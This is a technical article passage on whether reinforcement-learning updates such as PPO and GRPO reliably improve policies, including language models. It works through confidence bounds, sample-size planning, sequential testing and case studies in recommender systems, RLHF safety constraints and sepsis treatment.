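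Clipping also has a theoretical defence. According to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), the clipped objective defines no formal trust region but inherits a guarantee of monotonic improvement from mirror learning theory. If the new policy's average advantage is at least zero in every state, performance cannot fall, whichever states it visits. Keeping the old policy gives a clipped objective of zero in each state, so a policy that maximises the objective exactly has a value of at least zero in every state. Its true average advantage is at least as large as the clipped value, so it meets the condition.

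This argument needs no penalty constant, but it requires exact advantages and a policy that can be adjusted separately in every state. A neural network trained on a finite batch meets neither requirement.

### Language models

When PPO trains a language model, each action is a token (a word or part of a word), and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. The reward usually arrives only once the response is complete. *ETR* (2026) describes a popular variant, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to each prompt, so it doesn't need a second network to estimate values. It keeps PPO's clip and adds a penalty for diverging from a reference model.

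Papers on these methods, including *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), still present the trust-region bound as their foundation. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) states the bound with the worst-case divergence, then replaces that divergence with a batch average "for tractability". *SafeMed-R1* (2025), a paper on a medical model, extends the guarantee to GRPO, arguing that clipping "implicitly bounds the KL divergence". The evidence on PPO's update sizes contradicts that claim.

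Language models are normally trained with γ = 1 so that a reward at the end of a long response keeps its full value, but this makes the penalty C infinite. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (Li, Tsu and colleagues, 2026) proves that TRPO's theoretical trust region, which has radius (1 − γ)/(8γ), then contains only the old policy. The paper instead treats the radius as a setting to tune, and shows that PPO and GRPO in effect do the same.

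*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives a different bound, using the fact that responses have a limited length. Its penalty is 2T(T − 1)D² for responses of up to T tokens and rewards between 0 and 1. D is the largest total variation distance at any token, meaning the share of probability that moves between tokens. At T = 1,000, the penalty is below 1 only if D is below about 0.0007.

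PPO's clip does not control this quantity. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio of new to old probability is 0.81, so the clip allows the change, although it moves 0.19 of the probability, about 270 times the limit above. A rare token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100 and triggers the clip, although the change moves only 0.0099 of the probability.

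In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tightened the bounds. For 4,096 tokens and a KL limit of 0.0001 per token, the classical bound on the prediction error is 1,677, and their best bound is 4.1. The largest possible reward is 1, so an error bound of 4.1 excludes nothing, although they call their guarantees non-vacuous. Another of their formulas falls below 1 once the KL limit is about 0.000003. Their training runs used limits of 0.05 and above on the largest divergence.

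*EPIC* (2026) instead corrects exactly for the changed text by using importance ratios for everything that precedes each token, so it needs no penalty for changed visits. Its improvement result still assumes exact advantages and an exact maximum, and in practice ratios that accumulate over a long response can make estimates very noisy.

### Do the updates improve the model?

Widely used training algorithms do not reliably keep the guarantee. Li, Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on mathematics problems, and under PPO's clip its score deteriorated during training. One cause is that the generation software and the training software compute slightly different probabilities for the same model. In some architectures, a rounding error can also change which part of the network handles a token. If the generation software gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the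 training software gives it 0.9, the ratio of the second to the first is 900. (The paper prints these probabilities the other way round, which would give a ratio of about 0.001.) PPO's clip does not limit a high ratio when the response was bad, so the update can be very large.

Li and colleagues kept training stable by discarding every response that contained a token with a divergence above 0.05. A looser limit of 0.1 failed on its own but worked when combined with a limit on the average divergence. Qi and colleagues also report more stable training when they replace the ratio with a direct estimate of divergence.

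A falling curve is enough to show that improvement was not monotonic, but some updates may have made the model worse even if the curve rises. In the masking experiments, the model was tested on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and answered each one 32 times. At a score of 30%, the standard error from sampling the answers can be as high as 1.5 percentage points, so a small decline between two checks would be undetectable.

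### Tighter steps

Pirotta and colleagues proposed safe policy iteration in 2013 to make the original guarantee less wasteful, and *Safe Policy Iteration* (Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021) extended the method. Like conservative policy iteration, it mixes two policies, but it replaces worst-case constants with problem-specific measures of how much the policies differ in the states they visit and how widely the average advantage varies between states.

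In the earlier two-state example, safe policy iteration mixes in 2.8% of the new policy and guarantees a gain of 0.0069, compared with 0.0003 for conservative policy iteration and 0.0095 for the best mixture.

That calculation assumes exact values, including the advantage in a state the current policy never visits. When working with estimates from data, Metelli and colleagues use the largest possible values instead, and the guaranteed gain drops back to 0.0003 even if the policy advantage is known perfectly. Some benefit can remain when the current policy is partly random. For example, if a website shows two adverts equally often, switching to just one of them is half as large a change as the worst case, which makes the guaranteed gain four times larger.

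This version does cover sampling error, for problems with a finite table of states. Choosing the new policy and estimating its advantage takes

N = (32n_a²/(9e²)) × ln( 2|Π|/δ )

trajectories, where n_a is the number of actions, |Π| the number of policies considered and e the accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. For the 4 × 4 gridworld with its 4¹⁵ policies, e = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 139,000 trajectories per update. Conservative policy iteration needed 1.96 million, but its δ covered the whole run and it estimated advantages more accurately. Here δ covers a single update, and the guaranteed gain from that update can be arbitrarily small.

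### A floor that only rises

*Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where a neural network or another approximation replaces the table of values. Approximation errors can then make policies oscillate or get worse, even with unlimited data.

Reliable policy iteration puts two conditions on the value estimates. No estimate may fall from one round to the next, and none may exceed the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate of what follows under the current policy. The second condition keeps every estimate at or below the true value. Among the sets of estimates that meet both conditions, the algorithm picks the one furthest from the previous set.

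The result is a lower bound on performance that never decreases, but the policy itself can still get worse. If the lower bound rises from 0.20 to 0.22, true performance could fall from 0.30 to 0.23 without violating the guarantee. A conservative variant mixes policies and has a bound for each step, but Eshwar and colleagues point out that this bound measures improvement from the estimate, not from the old policy's true performance.

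The proofs require exact transition probabilities and rewards, so they do not cover sampling error and give no sample size. In an inventory problem with 50 stock levels, reliable policy iteration found better policies on average than conservative or safe policy iteration, although those two often had more accurate value estimates. A neural-network version matched or beat a standard algorithm on five simulated robot tasks. Its value estimates mostly stayed below the measured returns but sometimes slightly exceeded them early in training. The method can get stuck when no available estimate satisfies both conditions and improves on the last. Eshwar and colleagues see this as a tradeoff for preventing harmful updates.

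### Measuring afterwards

The argument for dropping the constants is that worst cases are rare and performance is easy to check. *Constrained Policy Optimization* reports that trust-region steps "usually give monotonic improvements" despite the approximations. In the advert example, the theorem required about 1,550 updates to guard against a danger that did not exist. A team working in a simulator can take large steps, run each new policy and go back to a saved copy if the score falls, so a bad update wastes only computing time.

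Measuring a policy's performance also takes data, though a manageable amount. If a team saves 1,000 policies during training and wants to rely on the best score, the earlier Hoeffding test needs 1,981 trajectories for each policy. Alternatively, the team can pick one policy and test it on 600 fresh trajectories.

This defence is much weaker when each trajectory is a patient. If an update lowers a treatment's success rate from 95% to 90%, testing the new policy on 600 patients leads to about 30 additional failures. PPO also collects new data with every intermediate policy, so bad updates would harm patients during training too. Importance sampling can test a candidate policy on existing records without exposing more patients to it, however the policy was trained. But if the candidate differs greatly from the policy that produced the records, few of them will have much weight in the estimate.

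## How can a team decide how much data to collect?

A team can calculate in advance how many trajectories it needs to test a candidate policy, whatever algorithm produced it. The calculation depends on a few choices that the team should make before looking at any data, because choices made afterwards tend to favour the candidate.

### Fixing the terms of the test

Suppose the team knows from long use that the website's baseline policy has a performance of 0.28. The team sets δ at 0.05 and the admissible loss ζ at 0, so the floor is also 0.28. It must also choose the smallest gain worth having, which is 0.02 here because a smaller gain would not justify switching policies.

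The sample size depends on the candidate's distance above the floor, Δ, which equals the gain plus ζ. If the site accepted a loss of 0.02, Δ would double to 0.04 and the test would need a quarter as much data. But a candidate with a performance of 0.26 would then satisfy the guarantee.

The team must also decide how often a candidate with the smallest worthwhile gain should pass. Statisticians call this probability the power of the test, and 80% is a common choice. For the normal approximation, Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Mean*, an online calculator, uses the formula

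n = ( σ(z₁ + z₂) / Δ )²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the returns. The candidate passes if its average return is at least z₁ standard errors above the floor, and z₁ is 1.645 for δ = 0.05. For 80% of samples to clear that line, the candidate's true performance has to be another z₂ = 0.842 standard errors above it. With a variance of 0.01, n = (0.1 × 2.487/0.02)² = 154.6, so the test needs 155 trajectories. Hall, in *The Statistical Power Of One-Sample Location Hypothesis Tests*, provides tables of sample sizes for a variance of 1. To use them, a team divides Δ by σ, which gives 0.2 here.

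### Estimating the variance and the range

A team usually has to estimate the variance from a pilot, a small preliminary dataset. If the pilot data come from another policy, the relevant variance is that of the importance-weighted returns.

Small pilots estimate the variance poorly. Suppose 30 returns from a normal distribution have a sample variance of 0.01. At 95% confidence, the true variance could be as high as 0.0164, in which case the test would need 254 trajectories. With 100 pilot returns, the upper limit falls to 0.0128, and the test would need 199. A team that underestimates the variance will collect too little data, which makes a good candidate more likely to fail the test. As long as the test uses fresh data, the mistake doesn't raise a bad candidate's chance of passing.

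The team should calculate the range from the two policies and the reward limits, since a pilot rarely contains the largest possible weight. On the ten-page website, a weight can reach 110 even if no pilot visitor has a weight above 20.

Thomas and colleagues predict the test's lower bound during their search, and a team can make the same prediction from pilot data. The team uses the mean and variance of the pilot's capped returns, and the planned number of test trajectories in the rest of the formula. If the pilot has a mean of 0.30 and a variance of 0.01, and the cap is 1, the predicted lower bound is 0.271 for 500 trajectories and 0.281 for 900. If the predicted bound is exactly at the floor, the candidate has only about an even chance of passing, so the team should plan to collect somewhat more data.

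The table applies the 80% standard to four tests, for bell-shaped returns between 0 and 1. The last two columns assume the team uses a fifth of its trajectories to find the candidate.

| Test | Test trajectories | Total with search | Total if the gain is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 155 | 194 | 774 |
| Gaffke (exact) | about 190 | about 235 | about 850 |
| Empirical Bernstein (exact) | 991 | 1,239 | 3,394 |
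| Hoeffding (exact) | 4,278 | 5,348 | 21,388 |

Halving the gain quadruples the amount of data required under the normal approximation and Hoeffding's inequality. Under the empirical Bernstein bound, the amount less than triples because part of the bound's margin shrinks as 1/n.

### Finding the candidate and measuring the baseline

If the team collects 194 trajectories, only 39 are left for the search. An average of 39 returns has a standard error of 0.016, nearly as large as the gain the team is looking for, so a team searching over many policies could easily pick one that scored well by chance. The 194 trajectories are enough only if the search is easy or the team already has a promising candidate.

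Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, compared three ways of splitting the data on a simulated recommender system. When the environment did not change, the average improvement was 0.48 when the search used a quarter of the data, 0.62 when it used half and 0.56 when it used three quarters. An even split would bring the website's total to 310 trajectories.

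The plan so far treats the baseline's performance as known. If the team has to estimate it, it can follow Chandak and colleagues and approve the candidate only if the candidate's lower bound exceeds the baseline's upper bound, with each bound using half of δ. If the team collects equal amounts of fresh data for the two policies, it then needs 653 trajectories from each under the normal approximation, or 1,306 in total. Computing a single bound on the difference between the averages reduces this to 310 from each. If the site already has 10,000 baseline trajectories, two separate bounds suffice, and the candidate needs only about 240.

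### What to do after a failed test

At 80% power, a candidate with a gain of exactly 0.02 fails one test in five. A failed test is therefore weak evidence against the candidate, and the team will be tempted to collect more data and test again. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* that this invalidates an ordinary confidence interval, because the interval assumes a sample size fixed in advance and the sample size now depends on the data.

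If the team collects another 155 trajectories after a failed test and retests on all 310 at the same confidence level, the chance of approving a candidate just below the floor rises from 5% to about 8%. With unlimited retests, that chance can get arbitrarily close to 100%.

The plan should therefore state what happens if the candidate fails the test. The simplest rule is to keep the baseline and drop the candidate. Another option is to schedule several tests as data accumulates and divide δ among them. With four tests, each gets a failure probability of 0.0125, and the final one needs 238 trajectories in total for 80% power. If the tests are evenly spaced, a candidate with a gain of 0.02 has a 24% chance of passing the first, after 60 trajectories, and a nearly even chance of passing by the second.

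### Checking after every trajectory

A confidence sequence lets the team check the data as often as it likes. It consists of one bound for each sample size, all of which hold together:

Pr( Lₜ ≤ ρ for every t ) ≥ 1 − δ.

An ordinary bound can fail with probability δ at each t, so checking it repeatedly can raise the chance that it fails at least once. A confidence sequence keeps the chance of ever failing to at most δ. The team can therefore watch the bound as data arrive and deploy the candidate as soon as the bound passes the floor. This is called gated deployment.

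The betting method from the section on confidence bounds can provide such a sequence, because its 1-in-20 limit on wrongful approval holds however long the betting goes on. With well-chosen bets, a candidate with a gain of 0.02 has an even chance of passing within about 120 trajectories and an 80% chance within about 220, compared with 155 for an 80% chance in the fixed test. A team that checks continuously should plan for more trajectories, but the test will often end sooner.

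Planning is harder with some confidence sequences because no formula gives their width. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) presents sequences that are valid at every sample size and fairly narrow in experiments, but it doesn't prove how wide they will be. A team can still estimate how much data it needs by simulating the method on returns similar to those in its pilot. Waudby-Smith and colleagues give one sequence with an explicit formula, whose width after t observations can shrink in proportion to √(log log t / t). The log log t term grows very slowly, from 1.5 at 100 observations to 2.6 at a million.

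Like the betting bounds, these methods allow the behaviour policy to change during data collection and need no upper limit on the importance weights. However, they cover contextual bandits, where each person receives a single decision and one person's treatment does not affect who arrives next.

### Choosing the policy that collects the data

The team can also reduce the amount of data it needs by lowering the variance of its performance estimate. Collecting data with a behaviour policy other than the candidate may give a more precise estimate of the candidate's performance from the same number of trajectories. Liu, Chen and colleagues work out which behaviour policy to use in *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design*, which extends a 2024 conference paper.

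Suppose the candidate shows advert A with probability 0.8 and advert B with probability 0.2. Every visit with A returns 0.2 and every visit with B returns 0.7, so the candidate's performance is 0.30. Running the candidate gives returns with a variance of 0.04. The best behaviour policy chooses each advert in proportion to the candidate's probability times the size of the return, so it shows A 53% of the time. The importance-weighted return is then 0.30 whichever advert appears, so its variance is zero.

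Real returns are less predictable. If 0.2 and 0.7 are click probabilities and each return is 0 or 1, the best behaviour policy reduces the variance only from 0.21 to 0.186, because most of the variance comes from the randomness in whether each visitor clicks.

For longer trajectories, Liu and colleagues multiply the candidate's probability of each action by the square root of the expected squared return after that action. They use old records to estimate first the expected return and then the expected squared return. Errors in these estimates do not bias the final measurement if every action the candidate might take keeps a positive probability, but they can reduce the saving in data or even increase the amount of data needed.

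Their finite-sample theorem makes the cost of these errors explicit. The estimate is within ε of the candidate's true performance, with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂, if the number of new trajectories is at least

N = ( 2(σ² − Γ)/ε² + 2b/(3ε) ) × ln(2/δ₂).

Here σ² is the variance from running the candidate, Γ is a guaranteed reduction in that variance, and b bounds how far one weighted return can be from the true performance. The theorem assumes that, with probability at least 1 − δ₁, every estimated squared return has a relative error of at most α. In the click example, allowing for these errors removes 12% of the variance reduction at α = 0.2 and 88% at α = 0.5.

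With σ² = 0.01, ε = 0.02, δ₂ = 0.05 and b = 1, the formula gives 308 trajectories when Γ is zero. Halving the variance lowers this to 216, a saving of only 30%, because the term with b does not depend on the variance. This assumes b stays at 1, but large importance weights can increase it.

Liu and colleagues averaged 900 runs over 30 candidate policies for each problem. On a gridworld with 27,000 states, their method needed 540 steps to match the accuracy of running the candidate for 1,200 steps. With about twice as many old records, it needed 420, while the better of two earlier methods needed 990. In an online matching problem, the variance fell by 42% to 49%. On five simulated robot tasks, the method needed 35 to 81 episodes to match the accuracy of running the candidate for 100.

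These savings apply only to new data, since the method also needs old records. It works best for testing a single candidate the team has already chosen, because the best behaviour policy depends on the candidate. It also doesn't limit harm during data collection. If bad outcomes have large negative returns, the behaviour policy will choose actions that lead to them more often than the candidate would.

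### When the environment changes

A correct calculation can still give the wrong sample size or a worthless guarantee if its assumptions fail, for example if next month's visitors don't behave like last month's.

Chandak and colleagues studied a recommender system whose users' interests changed with the seasons. A standard method with a safety test never approved a worse policy when interests were constant, but it approved one 19.8% of the time when they changed slowly, against a target of 5%. The rate fell to 15.3% and 11.9% at two settings where interests changed faster, because faster change made the returns more variable, which widened the confidence intervals and led to fewer approvals.

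Slow change is also hard to detect in the data. A team could compare the average returns in the first and second halves of the test. With 155 trajectories, the difference has a standard error of 0.016, so a decline as large as the expected gain could go unnoticed. Comparing returns over several months of baseline records is a more sensitive check.

A worst-case allowance for changes in the environment is rarely useful. Suppose γ = 0.9, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the transition probabilities out of each state can shift by a total of 0.001 between episodes. The paper's bound then allows performance to change by 0.09 per episode. Over 155 episodes this adds up to 14, while performance itself can only range from −10 to 10.

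Chandak and colleagues therefore forecast performance from its trend. Their algorithm, SPIN, uses importance sampling to estimate how the candidate would have performed in each past episode, fits a curve to the estimates and extends it into the future. To measure uncertainty, it randomly flips the signs of the curve's errors, refits the curve and repeats this many times. SPIN approved a worse policy 4.7% of the time when change was slow and 6.6% when it was fastest. When nothing changed, its average improvement was 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the standard method.

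SPIN's guarantee is approximate and becomes accurate only as the number of episodes grows. The method assumes that performance changes smoothly and that past decisions do not cause the change. It can't predict a sudden change, such as one caused by damage to a robot.

### When the data leave something out

A small pilot can miss the importance weights that account for most of the variance. Waudby-Smith and colleagues describe a trial that gives a new treatment to one patient in five, but to only one in 1,000 in a small high-risk group. An estimate of the effect of treating everyone weights each treated patient by 5 in the main group and by 1,000 in the high-risk group.

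If the high-risk group makes up 1% of patients, a pilot with 500 patients has a 0.5% chance of including a treated high-risk patient. If it includes none and every treated patient has a return of 1, the team would estimate a variance of about 4. The true variance is about 14, so the test would need 3.5 times as many patients as planned. The team can spot this problem before collecting any data by calculating the possible weights for each kind of patient.

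Large samples can be just as lopsided. Thomas plotted the importance-weighted returns of 500,000 gridworld trajectories, and 357,160 of them fell into the first bar of the histogram. In such a sample, a few large values can determine the average. Recomputing the estimate without the ten largest weighted returns is a useful check, because a big change means that the average and the variance are both unreliable.

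Actions that never appear in the data cause a different error. Suppose the candidate would show a new advert, C, with probability 0.2, but the baseline never shows it. The average importance weight is then about 0.8 instead of 1 for one-page visits, and about 0.11 for ten-page visits. An average weight well below 1 in a large sample is a warning sign that the data may be missing actions the candidate would take.

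Thomas and colleagues note that importance sampling underestimates performance in this situation, because any return from advert C counts as zero. A lower bound on clicks is still valid, but the candidate will probably fail the test. The same error is dangerous if the test limits a harm such as complaints, because complaints that C would cause also count as zero.

If a team adjusts a candidate after each failure and retests it on the same records, it is using the test set to choose the candidate, and no one can detect this later without a log of every test. Chandak and colleagues deliberately reused test data to get narrower intervals, and found that the resulting error could be negligible compared with the error from wrongly assuming a constant environment. But their algorithm chose each new candidate using separate training data, so this result does not cover a team that tunes its candidate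 on the test results.

### Data used in recent case studies

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied a test of this kind to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They trained a model to be helpful while keeping its harm score, assigned by a second model, below a threshold. The model then answered held-out prompts and passed if an upper confidence bound on its average harm score was low enough.

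One experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model used 72,000 samples for training and 4,000 for the test. The test got about a twentieth of the data, compared with four fifths in the method of Thomas and colleagues, because training a large network takes far more data than estimating one average. With 4,000 answers and δ = 0.1, the margin is only 2% of the score's standard deviation. The candidate model can generate answers without any user seeing them, so the test requires no importance weights and puts nobody at risk.

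In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times with 1,000 training samples and δ = 0.1, and it never returned an unsafe model. A procedure that failed 10% of the time would have a 4% chance of avoiding failure in all 30 runs. But every candidate was safe and passed the test, so the experiment does not show how well the test rejects unsafe ones. The guarantee also relies on Student's t-test, on accurate harm scores and on future prompts resembling those in the test.

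Medical studies often have only old records. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, describes the 2025 OVISS study, which used reinforcement learning to decide when patients with septic shock should start vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure. From the records of more than 14,000 patients, the study projected that following the learned policy would multiply the odds of death by 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The model did not guide these patients' treatment, so this is an estimate of what would have happened if it had. The interval may also leave out errors from unrecorded differences between patients who received the drug early and those who received it late.

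A trial on new patients would avoid most of that problem. The same formula, adapted to compare two groups, gives the number of patients needed. If 30% of patients die under current practice, an odds ratio of 0.81 would reduce this to about 26%. Detecting that difference with 80% power and δ = 0.05 would take about 1,390 patients per group. If the true odds ratio were 0.91, the weak end of the interval, each group would need about 6,750.
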